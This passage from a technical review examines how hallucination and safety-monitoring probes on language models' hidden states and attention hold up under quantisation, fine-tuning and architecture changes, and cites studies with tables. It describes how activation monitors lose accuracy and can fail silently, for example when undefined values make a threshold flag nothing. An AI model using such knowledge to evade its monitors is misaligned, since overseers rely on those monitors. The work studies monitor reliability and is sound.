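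It is less clear which weights matter most. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, compared the statistics of attention weight matrices at 2 to 8 bits and concluded that the query and key matrices are more sensitive than the value and output matrices. But in tests by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, rounding the value matrices did more damage to Llama's answers. Of the questions it got wrong under full 4-bit quantisation, it still answered 90% correctly when only the query and key matrices were rounded to 4 bits, and 54% when only the value matrices were. The two results are compatible, because a matrix can change more and still have less effect on the answer. Stable answers are therefore weak evidence that the attention scores a probe reads, which depend directly on queries and keys, are also stable.

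In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) found no drastic change that would discourage quantisation. They compared 8-bit and 4-bit (NF4) versions of models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters against the 16-bit originals. Accuracy usually fell by 1% to 4%, and the share of "dead" neurons, whose activations stay near zero across the whole dataset, hardly changed. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, the share was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits.

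This is only weak evidence that a frozen probe will keep working, because a linear probe uses the values of active neurons, and these can change while the number of dead neurons stays the same. The study's other measures were less stable. The number of neurons that contributed strongly to predictions in Mistral-7B's first layer fell from 513 to 142 at 4 bits. Llama-2-7B's average confidence fell by 13% on one dataset and 11% on another, so a detector that uses output probabilities could need a new threshold.

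Quantisation can also change a model's answers. Rababah and colleagues show that if the original and quantised models each answer 60% of questions correctly, the share that both get right could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. So when each model writes its own answers, testing a probe before and after quantisation may mean comparing scores on different answers with different labels. Giving both models the same finished text isolates quantisation's effect on the internal numbers.

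### Why consistent errors are worse for a threshold

Weight rounding happens once, so the same error matrix E multiplies every input x. The resulting output error is Ex. If x̄ is the average input, this splits into two parts:

Ex = Ex̄ + E(x − x̄).

Quantisation error has a constant part, which is the same for every answer, and a part that varies between answers. A channel with a large activation on nearly every token would contribute mostly to the constant part, which shifts all of a linear probe's scores by the same amount.

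Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with a mean of 0, those of hallucinated answers have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of correct answers. The table compares a constant shift with random error of the same typical size.

| Change to the scores | AUROC | Correct answers flagged | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
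| None | 0.921 | 1.0% | 37% |
| Random error, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.912 | 1.3% | 38% |
| Every score rises by 0.3 | 0.921 | 2.1% | 49% |
| Every score falls by 0.3 | 0.921 | 0.4% | 27% |

The constant shift either more than doubles the probe's false alarms or makes it miss a quarter of the hallucinations it used to catch. Averaging increases the difference between the effects of a constant shift and random error. If a probe averages its score over 100 tokens with independent errors, a random error of 0.3 per token shrinks to 0.03, while a constant shift of 0.3 stays the same.

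Quantisation errors can also differ systematically between correct and hallucinated answers. If they raised the hallucination scores of correct answers and lowered those of hallucinated ones, AUROC would fall as well.

Activation rounding is harder to separate into these parts because it depends on each token's values. *ResCom* (2026) notes that different activations can round to the same numbers, so the rounded numbers alone are not enough to determine the error. Its correction uses the remainders discarded in rounding, and it raised a low-bit Llama-3-8B's accuracy on grade-school maths from 24.0% to 36.2%. A probe that reads only the rounded activations does not have the remainders.

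### Quantisation leaves a readable trace

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) give direct evidence in *Anosognosia in LLMs* that the error has a consistent part. They ran the same 3,000 prompts through 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using GPTQ for the quantised versions. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the version from one hidden state and tested it on held-out prompts, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

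On the prompt's last token, accuracy was at chance before the first quantised layer and almost 100% immediately after it. It fell in the last third of the layers but stayed above 80%. With hidden states averaged over the whole prompt, accuracy was about 70% to 90% from the first layer onwards. Prompt formatting may partly explain the last-token result. If every prompt ends with the same token, the early hidden states at that position vary little between prompts, so even a small constant error is easy to detect. This explanation applies less to the averaged states.

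The trace was mostly in the direction of the hidden state. Classifiers that used only the norm peaked at about 60% accuracy in the middle layers and fell to chance in the deep layers, while removing the norm did not reduce accuracy. This fits the algebra above, in which most errors barely change a vector's norm. Accuracy was just below 40% on the models' text, which contained almost no trace, so monitoring a model's output would be a poor way to detect changes in its internal numbers.

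This classifier could not have worked on new prompts if the error pointed in an unrelated direction for every prompt. However, Izawa and colleagues did not test a hallucination probe. Their classifier could search thousands of dimensions for any direction that separates the versions, whereas a frozen hallucination probe has one fixed direction. If those two directions are at right angles, the classifier could identify a model's precision perfectly while the hallucination score stayed the same.

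The trace that quantisation leaves also depends on the method. The researchers trained an adapter to make a model output its own bit-width, and the adapted model was 100% accurate on the GPTQ versions used in training. However, it labelled every 8-bit model made with AWQ or plain rounding as 16-bit. Even changing GPTQ's group size from 128 to 64 or 256 sharply reduced accuracy. A probe that passes a test on one 4-bit version of a model could therefore fail on another.

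### When an error changes a decision

Whether a quantisation error changes a model's result depends on the size of the error and how close the model was to a different result. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, measured both for systems that pick the highest-scoring item from a list. If no score moves by more than ε, the top item is certain to stay on top when it leads the second by at least 2ε, because it can lose at most ε and another item can gain at most ε.

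The researchers compared classification, which ranks classes, with retrieval, which ranks documents or images. Plain 4-bit rounding changed the top result for 3% to 6% of inputs in classification and 33% to 46% in retrieval. The top result's typical lead, divided by 2ε, was 5.73 in classification and 0.081 in retrieval. They attribute this difference to training, because a classifier learns to separate the right class from all the others, while a retrieval model learns to separate a relevant document from only a sample of irrelevant ones.

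Across 2,118 combinations of model, task and quantisation setting, this ratio had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the share of changed results. The lead alone had a correlation of −0.58. The error alone had almost none, at 0.05, which is a good reason not to judge a format by its average rounding error.

One of their experiments comes close to testing a frozen probe. They fitted linear classifiers on full-precision text embeddings, the vectors a model produces for whole texts, and applied the classifiers unchanged to the quantised model's embeddings. They also used the same embeddings for retrieval, and the table gives the share of top results that changed.

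| Dataset | Frozen classifier, 4-bit | Retrieval, 4-bit | Frozen classifier, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (types of banking query) | 4.8% | 32.0% | 24.6% |
| MTOPIntent (requests to an assistant) | 6.4% | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| Emotion | 14.8% | 48.6% | 44.2% |

The classifiers were much more stable than retrieval at 4 bits, but they still changed up to one decision in seven. A changed decision is not always a new mistake, since some of the original decisions were wrong.

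A hallucination probe compares one score with a fixed threshold, so quantisation can change only the score. The probe's decision on an answer therefore stays the same if the score starts more than ε from the threshold. With a strict threshold, many hallucinated answers can score close to the threshold even when the probe separates hallucinated from correct answers well on average. In the invented example above, 22% of the hallucinated answers start within 0.3 of the threshold, compared with 1.7% of the correct ones.

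## Tests of probes on quantised models

Researchers have tested probes on quantised models in three ways. Fitting a new probe on the quantised model shows whether the model's internal signals still separate hallucinated answers from correct ones. Running the same finished text through the original and quantised models, and scoring both runs with the original probe, shows whether that probe still works without retraining. Letting the quantised model write its own answers shows whether quantisation changes the text the probe scores.

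A probe that does well on one test may do badly on another. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, with hallucinated answers near (1, 0) and correct ones near (−1, 0), and a change to the model moves the two groups to (0, 1) and (0, −1). A refitted probe would separate them perfectly, but the old probe, which uses only the first coordinate, would give every answer about the same score. A frozen probe that does well on fixed text may still flag different answers in use, because the quantised model makes different mistakes from the original.

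Most of the evidence on hallucination comes from refitted probes. The large tests of frozen probes cover safety properties instead, such as whether a prompt is harmful.

### Refitted probes

Aiersilan reported AUROCs from 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes, all on 4-bit models. Aiersilan loaded the weights of three models in NF4 and ran the computations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. The weights then take 4.5 to 5.5 GB, so the experiment fits on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. For each model, dataset and layer, Aiersilan fitted a probe on 70% of the items and tested it on 20%, and repeated this with three random seeds.

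These scores show that a hallucination signal is easy to read at 4 bits, at least in answers supplied with a benchmark. Aiersilan fitted every probe on the quantised model, so the scores do not test a frozen probe. There was also no 16-bit run for comparison, so they cannot show how much of the signal quantisation removed. Aiersilan calls the results comparable to published full-precision ones, but those came from different models and data. The HaluEval scores are especially uninformative because wording alone is nearly enough to separate correct from hallucinated answers in that benchmark, and such an obvious cue would probably remain detectable despite a lot of rounding error.

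Aiersilan's attention-entropy scores come from the same 4-bit models. The high scores on HaluEval show that attention entropy can separate hallucinated answers from correct ones at 4 bits, but there is again no 16-bit baseline.

*Empirical Analysis of Internal Hallucination Detection in Quantized LLMs* has a baseline for 8-bit weights. It fitted detectors separately on the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 128 examples per dataset and five-fold cross-validation.

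| Detector and dataset | AUROC at 16 bits | AUROC at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, TruthfulQA | 0.702 | 0.708 |
| Mahalanobis distance, CommonsenseQA | 0.701 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe, CommonsenseQA | 0.830 | 0.852 |

All three scores rose slightly, but probably by chance. The linear probe's score on CommonsenseQA had a standard deviation of 0.040 across the study's main 16-bit runs, which is larger than any change in the table. In a single 8-bit run on Qwen2.5-7B, the linear probe scored 0.927 on TruthfulQA and 0.912 on CommonsenseQA. The best layers, 19 and 18 of 28, were in the same range as in the 16-bit runs. So 8-bit weights did not destroy the signal, but tests this small could easily miss a loss of two or three points.

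The same study tested a detector that adds a summary of the attention maps to the hidden state. On the 8-bit 7B model, its scores were within 0.0003 of the plain linear probe's. The attention features added almost nothing, so the test doesn't show how quantisation affects them.

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, compared Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits with a 4-bit AWQ version. They asked each model whether simple statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, were true. At every layer, they fitted a logistic regression on the hidden state just before the model's answer. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning the wording of one topic.

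In both versions, the probe's accuracy rose steeply through the lower layers and levelled off near 100%, even when the prompt told the model to lie. However, this probe predicts whether the supplied statement is true, not whether the model's answer is right. The 16-bit model did separate true and false statements better on another measure, the ratio of the variance between the two groups to the variance within each group. Accuracy near 100% can hide a loss of separation, and a smaller gap between the groups leaves less room for error at a fixed threshold.

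Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested gray-box detectors on models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, computing semantic entropy from ten sampled answers per question. AUROC fell slightly at lower precision, but the ranking of detectors stayed largely the same. The ranking also includes a white-box probe, a logistic regression on hidden states. Their main comparison uses win rates, which measure how often one detector beats another but not how much accuracy either one lost. The entropy in this study comes from output probabilities, so the results do not apply to attention entropy.

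### Duan's test of frozen probes

The most extensive test of frozen probes is by Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* The probes monitor safety properties, not hallucination, but they have the same form as many hallucination probes: a logistic regression on the residual stream. There are four targets:

- whether a prompt is harmful
- whether it contains personal information
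- whether it describes a high-stakes situation, using synthetic examples
- whether it is really unsafe or only resembles an unsafe request.

Duan fitted the probes on the 16-bit versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, at the last token of the prompt and at six layers from 4 to 24. For each combination of model, target and layer, Duan fitted five probes, each on a different 85% of the training data. Duan then changed the model, ran the same test prompts through it and applied the old probes to the new hidden states.

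The changes included five quantisation formats and several kinds of fine-tuning. LoRA reduces the compute and memory needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training small matrices that add to them. A developer can keep these matrices separate or merge them into the weights. QLoRA trains the same kind of matrices on top of a 4-bit model.

Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more in AUROC as a large loss, and called a probe unusable if its AUROC fell below 0.70. The analysis covers only probes that started at 0.75 or above. In the table, a case is one probe tested on one changed model.

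| Change to the model | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Large losses | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across the 840 quantised cases, 16 probes (1.9%) had a large loss and none became unusable. The contrast with fine-tuning does not depend on Duan's exact cut-off for a large loss. At any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantised cases qualify, compared with more than 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Quantisation also had little effect at any of the six layers, including the middle ones where hallucination probes often work best.

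The 840 cases are not independent, because they fall into 168 combinations of model, layer and test prompts, each shared by five probes. The 16 large losses could come from as few as five combinations or as many as 16. Duan's 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 3.1% treats the cases as independent, so it is probably too narrow. Large losses are uncommon whether counted by case or by combination. Leaving out the synthetic high-stakes probes raises the rate to 2.5% (16 of 630), so none of the large losses involved those probes.

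A more serious limitation is that Duan's comparison of quantisation with fine-tuning uses only AUROC. In the previous section's invented example, a shift that left AUROC unchanged doubled the false alarms at a fixed threshold. AUROC also understates losses at strict thresholds. Across all the model changes, the high-stakes probes lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC, but the share of positives they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points. Only a third of those cases are quantised models, so these figures do not estimate the effect of quantisation. They do show that a small change in AUROC is weak evidence that a probe will still work well when very few false alarms are acceptable.

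### Why fine-tuning does more damage

Refitting the probes after the model had changed recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases Duan tested. Most of the information was still in the model, but the old probe's direction no longer matched it, much as in the two-coordinate example above. Duan suggests that quantisation does less damage than fine-tuning because it is designed to preserve the model's outputs, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change them. This explanation is sensible, but the study does not identify which directions move.

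Nearly the same set of probes failed whether the LoRA matrices were merged into the weights or kept separate, so the failures come from the training and not from how the developer serves the model.

The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is uneven because Duan trained LoRA on three kinds of data (general instructions, safety and privacy) and QLoRA only on safety data. QLoRA looks worse, but the gap between 43% and 54% may reflect the training data as much as the 4-bit model underneath. The QLoRA figure is also poor evidence that 4-bit weights break probes, since NF4 is the same format without the training, and large losses under INT8 and NF4 together were rare.

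Losses also varied widely by target. Over all the changes, 57% of the personal-information probes had a large loss, compared with 8% of those that separate unsafe requests from lookalikes. This is probably partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information. But these probes also started with the weakest signal, with a median AUROC of 0.848 against 0.993. Hallucination probes on a model's own answers often start at around 0.8 or lower, so they may be more fragile than Duan's average probe.

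Hallucination probes also tend to be applied to the answer, whereas Duan's main results are for probes on the prompt. In a smaller check with 12 cases, probes on the model's response lost 0.082 in AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt. That check was meant to explain the damage from fine-tuning, so it is only weak evidence about quantisation, but it is a reason not to assume that the 1.9% figure applies to hallucination probes.

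Duan also tried to predict the losses from facts available before the model changes, such as the probe's starting AUROC, its layer and the distance between the two classes. For a type of change left out of the training data, the predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual ones, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. For a model left out of the training data, the advantage shrank to 0.026, below the 0.05 Duan had set as the threshold for success, which is not surprising with only two models. The predictions could help a team decide which probes to retest first, but they don't replace retesting.

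### A smaller model that lost more

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on two Qwen2.5 models. They fitted linear probes to recognise unsafe prompts in XSTest, a dataset of unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them, then froze the probes. The table shows the change in AUROC in percentage points, averaged over the same six layers that Duan used.

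| Model | NF4 | INT8 | LoRA or QLoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.6 | −2.3 | −8.0 to −9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.2 | −0.3 | −4.8 to −8.1 |

The 7B results agree with Duan's. The losses on the 3B model are larger and occurred mostly in one of the six layers. If that layer accounted for the whole loss, its probe would have lost about 22 points under NF4 and 14 under INT8. An average loss of 3.6 points can therefore include a probe too damaged to use. The 3B result is the best evidence so far that quantisation alone can seriously damage a frozen linear probe, and that 8-bit weights are not automatically safe.

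Duan's results do not support explaining the difference by size, even though a smaller model has less redundancy to absorb rounding error. Gemma-2-2B is smaller than the 3B model, yet at most 3% of its cases can have had a large loss, because Duan found only seven such losses under INT8 and NF4 across both models. Bakker and Louizos describe the 3B model as one of Duan's, but Duan's smaller model was Gemma, so the 3B result is new evidence and does not contradict an earlier test of the same model. The cause may be specific to that layer, such as an outlier in its activations, but the experiment did not test for one.

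Bakker and Louizos also tested a probe that represents each prompt by its distance from a fixed set of examples, using all six layers together. Its score fell by at most 0.3 points when the model was quantised.

### No direct test of attention, entropy or norm detectors

All the frozen probes above are linear probes on hidden states or similar probes. None of these studies fits a detector based on source attention, attention entropy or vector norms at full precision and then applies it unchanged to a quantised model. Aiersilan's entropy scores come closest, but without a 16-bit run we can't tell whether a threshold chosen at 16 bits would still have worked.

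Indirect evidence is mixed. Zhou, Cao and colleagues found that attention entropy was only slightly higher at 4 bits than at 16, which suggests that rankings based on entropy might still hold. But if entropy rises slightly for most answers, a detector that flags high attention entropy would raise more false alarms at its old threshold. Norms should be fairly stable, but that is of limited use without better evidence that they detect hallucinations.

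A proper test would be easy to run. It would compute each detector's signals for the same finished, labelled answers on the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of the model, then report the AUROC and the false-alarm rate at the threshold set on the 16-bit version. Methods that select particular heads, such as RAUQ and TOHA, would also need a check on whether they select the same heads in both versions.

### When the model writes different text

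Small numerical differences can change what a model writes, even without low-bit weights. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how such differences affect probes. The tests ran three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in one 32-bit and two 16-bit formats, with 4, 8 or 16 prompts processed at a time. The study did not quantise the weights to 8 or 4 bits.

The batch size, which is the number of prompts processed together, can change the order in which a graphics card adds numbers, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

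Khatri's probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. The table gives the share of examples that the same probe classified differently in two runs. "Different text" means the two runs produced different tokens at one or more of the positions Khatri recorded.

| Token the probe reads | All examples | Same text | Different text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
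| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Nearly all the instability comes from differences in the generated text. At the prompt, where both runs have the same input, the probe's verdict changed only 0.11% of the time, even for examples whose outputs later diverged. These examples were therefore hardly more fragile than the others before the model started writing.

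In bfloat16, changing only the batch size gave a different first token for 2.1% of examples, and by the 20th token the two runs differed for 25%. In the 32-bit format, changing the batch size changed no tokens or verdicts. A probe's verdict is more stable than the model's choice of token because the model chooses from about 100,000 tokens, and the top two often have almost the same score.

Comparing only average scores would miss most of these changes. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy changed by 0.31 percentage points on average and AUROC by only 0.05. The verdict changes almost cancelled out, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other.

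These figures need some adjustment before they apply to hallucination probes. A film review is positive or negative whatever the model writes after it, so if two verdicts on the same review differ, one must be wrong. A hallucination probe judges the model's answer, so its verdict should change if the model answers a question with Paris in one run and Cape Town in another.

The 0.08% figure is also not a good estimate for quantised models, because bfloat16 rounding moved hidden states by only about 1%, far less than the 4-bit errors implied by *SPEAR*'s measurements. Errors that large would probably change the text more often, and could also change more verdicts on identical text.

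### When a number format breaks down

One of Khatri's combinations, Gemma-3-4B in float16, failed completely. Float16 rounds about eight times more finely than bfloat16, but it cannot represent anything above 65,504, and some of the model's activations exceed that limit. Every hidden state that Khatri recorded from the middle of the network onwards came out as "not a number", the code for an undefined result, and so did every set of output scores.

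A probe that reads a state with undefined values gives an undefined score. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, checking whether an undefined value exceeds a threshold returns false. A system that flags scores above a threshold would therefore flag nothing, just as it would if every answer were good. Khatri left this configuration out of the results and recommends that systems detect it and refuse to run.

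This can matter for quantised models because most weight-only formats still compute activations in 16 bits, and readers cannot tell from a label such as "4-bit" which 16-bit format is used. Aiersilan's models used bfloat16, which has roughly the same range as a 32-bit format.

### Changed error rates

Low-bit weights also change how often a model is wrong, and the size of the change depends on the quantisation method as well as the number of bits. Fu and colleagues measured how often models correctly judged statements as true or false, including combined statements that join two simple ones with "and".

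| Model and type of statement | 16 bits | 4 bits, GPTQ | 4 bits, AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, simple | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, combined | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, simple | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, combined | 92% | 93% | 74% |

Most of the differences are small, but the AWQ version of Qwen2.5-14B made about three times as many errors on combined statements as the original. One 2-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B fell to 68% on simple statements and 49% on negated ones.

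Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Secure or Suspect?*, found much larger changes when they asked Qwen models of five sizes for commands that install packages for the programming language Go. They counted a package as hallucinated if its web address did not work. With 8-bit weights, the hallucination rate typically rose by a few percentage points. With 4-bit weights, it nearly reached 100% for the smallest model on one set of prompts. Yet the rate fell from 34% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. The researchers call this drop surprising and do not explain it. It contradicts their summary that quantisation consistently increases hallucination.

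Such changes affect a probe's usefulness even if the probe itself works exactly as before. The share of its flags that are right, known as its precision, is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of answers that are hallucinated, r is the share of hallucinated answers that the probe flags, and f is the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake. At a fixed threshold, r and f may stay the same while π changes.

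The table applies this to three of Haque and colleagues' comparisons. The study measured the hallucination rates but did not test a probe, so the last two columns assume a hypothetical one that flags 60% of hallucinated packages and 10% of real ones. MBPP is a set of basic programming tasks.

| Model, prompts and weights | Packages hallucinated | Flags that are right | Unflagged packages that are hallucinated |
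|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, Stack Overflow, original | 40.6% | 80% | 23% |
| 0.5B, Stack Overflow, 8-bit | 43.0% | 82% | 25% |
| 0.5B, MBPP, original | 53.6% | 87% | 34% |
| 0.5B, MBPP, 4-bit | 98.8% | 99.8% | 97% |
| 7B, Stack Overflow, original | 34.0% | 76% | 19% |
| 7B, Stack Overflow, 4-bit | 10.2% | 41% | 5% |

When the model makes more errors, the probe's precision rises, which is easy to mistake for an improvement in the probe itself. In the fourth row, almost every flag is right, but only because almost every package is hallucinated, and nearly all the packages that pass the check are hallucinated too. In the last row, the model is much more reliable, and most of the probe's flags are false alarms. AUROC would not reflect these changes, because it does not depend on the share of answers that are hallucinated.

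The assumption that r and f stay the same is also optimistic, because the errors that quantisation adds may differ from those the probe learned to recognise. For example, a model that lost a fact through rounding could produce a wrong answer with different activations from a model that never learned the fact. To find out, someone would have to label a sample of the quantised model's answers and measure r and f again.

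## How changes of architecture break the signals

Quantisation rounds a model's numbers but leaves its layers, heads and modules in place. Moving a probe to a model with a different architecture can break it in four ways. The probe's input can have the wrong length, the same coordinate can represent different features in the two models, the same measurement can mean something different, or the new model may never compute the measurement. Of these, only a wrong input length reliably produces an error message.

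Tests of attention-based hallucination detectors on the newer designs are hard to find, so most of the effects on attention signals described here are deductions from how each design works. The measurements come from studies of the designs and from probes on hidden states.

### Different numbers of layers and heads

A probe with one input per head fits only models with the same number of heads. A lookback probe has 1,024 inputs on Llama-2-7B but 672 on Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers of 24 heads. SinkProbe, by Binkowski and colleagues, has as many inputs as the number of heads times the number of scores it keeps per head. Hidden states also vary in size, from 2,048 coordinates in Qwen2.5-3B to 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. *EnsemHalDet* (2026), a detector for vision-language models, trains one classifier per head and one per layer, or 1,056 classifiers for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads.

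A length mismatch normally stops the program, which is the safest outcome. Cutting or padding the probe's input to fit prevents the error, but the values may still not be comparable across models, because "head 12 of layer 9" only identifies a position. Two heads in a layer can swap places, along with their parts of the output matrix, without changing anything the model computes. This is one reason Bar-Shalom and colleagues found almost no correlation between lookback values at matching positions in two models of the same shape.

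A layer number can be ambiguous when a model runs some layers more than once. GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, runs layers 27 to 54 twice for every token, according to Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. Each token therefore goes through 106 layer runs, although the model has only 78 distinct layers. The halfway point is layer 39 if one counts distinct layers, but layer 53, on its first pass, if one counts runs. A script that records hidden states at layer 39 also receives two per token, and if it keeps only the latest, it discards the first without any warning.

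### Same shape, different coordinates

A hidden-state probe that works on one model may fail on another with the same width and depth. Suppose that hidden states in model A have two coordinates, with a hallucinated answer at (2, 1) and a correct one at (1, 2). A probe with weights (1, −1) scores them 1 and −1. A later module in the model computes 3x + y from the same coordinates and gets 7 and 5.

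Model B has model A's hidden states rotated by 90 degrees, to (−1, 2) and (−2, 1). Its later module computes −x + 3y, so it also gets 7 and 5, and the two models produce identical outputs. But the probe from model A scores both answers −3 and cannot separate them. If model B's states were rotated by 180 degrees instead, the probe would score the answers −1 and 1 and rank them in the wrong order.

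The training objective depends on a model's outputs, so it does not fix the orientation of the hidden states. There is therefore no reason to expect the direction a probe learns on one model to work on another that was trained separately, and the hidden states of two such models differ by more than a rotation.

Bakker and Louizos tested whether linear probes transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional hidden states. They fitted the probes at layer 25 on multiple-choice trivia questions, some to predict which option the model would choose and others to predict which option was correct. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.480 when applied unchanged to the other model, compared with 0.966 for probes used on the model they were fitted on (averaged over six models).

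The average covers 24 combinations of dataset, target and direction, with scores from 0.196 to 0.695. The lowest score was for predicting the correct option on science questions after a move from Llama to Mistral, where the probe ranked about four in five pairs the wrong way round. Other scores varied widely between random seeds. A raw probe moved to a new model can therefore do worse than flagging answers at random, and there is no way to predict this without labelled answers from the new model.

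Probes that used distances to a shared set of examples instead of raw coordinates averaged 0.940 between the same two models, so the information was still there. New probes trained on three newer models scored 0.886 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.924 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.930 on GPT-OSS-20B on TruthfulQA questions with two options. These models differ from Llama in their attention, normalisation or feed-forward modules, so a readable signal in the hidden states does not depend on the Llama design. However, the probes predicted the right option before the model answered, which is easier than finding errors in free text.

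Probes that use attention weights, vector lengths or the angles between hidden states avoid the coordinate problem, but some new designs change what these quantities measure.

### Gates and learned sink terms

A head with nothing useful to read can put its weight on an attention sink. Gated attention gives it another way to contribute almost nothing, by multiplying its output by numbers between 0 and 1:

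gated output = output ⊙ σ(xW).

Here x is the current token's normalised hidden state, W is a learned matrix, σ is the logistic function and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without gates in various positions. The best gated version reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. The gated model also predicted text slightly better, which gives developers a reason to adopt the design. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses it (Kim, Shin and Park, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, 2026).

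Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, add a learned number b for each head to the softmax:

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(zₖ)),

where zⱼ is the raw score of token j. The extra term can absorb weight that would otherwise go to a sink, so the weights on actual tokens add up to less than 1.

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the opening token and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over nine tokens, six from the source and three from the answer. Its entropy is 0.54 nats. If a head in a gated model puts no weight on the opening token and spreads all of it evenly over the same nine tokens, its entropy is 2.20 nats. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which a learned sink term absorbs the 0.9.

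| Signal | Ordinary sink | Gate, no sink | Learned sink term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 0.54 | 2.20 | 0.45 |
| HeadEntropy (1 − Σp²) | 0.19 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Source attention, without the opening token | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Lookback ratio, opening token left out | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lookback ratio, opening token counted as source | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The head divides its attention among the nine meaningful tokens in the same way in all three cases, but a rule that flags entropy above 1 nat would flag only the gated model. With the learned sink term, ordinary entropy makes the head look highly concentrated, while HeadEntropy makes it look almost perfectly diffuse. Both results are artefacts of weights that add up to 0.1 instead of 1. Van Dijk's divergence, calculated directly from these weights, would be −0.22, although a true divergence is never negative. Dividing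 the weights by their sum makes this column match the gated one.

Only the lookback ratio computed without the opening token stays the same, because a factor common to all the weights cancels out. This is a good reason to leave that token out.

These numbers are invented, and a real gated model might not distribute its attention over the remaining tokens in the same way. Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on four Llama, Phi and Mistral models, none of which has gated attention. Removing sinks might make entropy a better detector, since low entropy could no longer mean that a head was just attending to the first token. That would need testing, and any threshold set on a model with sinks would be useless either way.

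Gates also make attention weights a poorer guide to what a head contributes to the output. A head can put 0.67 of its attention on the source while its gate multiplies the output by 0.05. Such a low gate value would not be unusual, because the average in the best model by Qiu and colleagues was 0.116. Sun and colleagues argue that attention sinks substitute for a gate in models that lack one. If they are right, adding a gate moves the evidence that a head is inactive from the attention map to the gate, so a probe for a gated model should probably read both.

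The gate also creates a second point where a probe could read each head's output. *EnsemHalDet* reads this output before the output matrix, which in a gated model could mean before or after the gate. Kim and colleagues compared the two points in a gated Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters. After the gate, the directions they examined kept only 4% to 5% of their energy (squared length), or about a fifth of their length. The change also varied by direction. With standardised coordinates, directions closely aligned with sinks kept 74% of their variance, while weakly aligned ones kept 94.5%. A probe fitted at one point would therefore need more than a new threshold to work at the other.

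### Sinks and massive activations can change separately

Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur on the same tokens. To test whether a design that removes one also removes the other, Sun and colleagues trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model, most of them on 100 billion tokens. In the table, the sink ratio measures how common strong sinks are among the attention heads.

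| Variant | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each module | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| One gate per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Heads of 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
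| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

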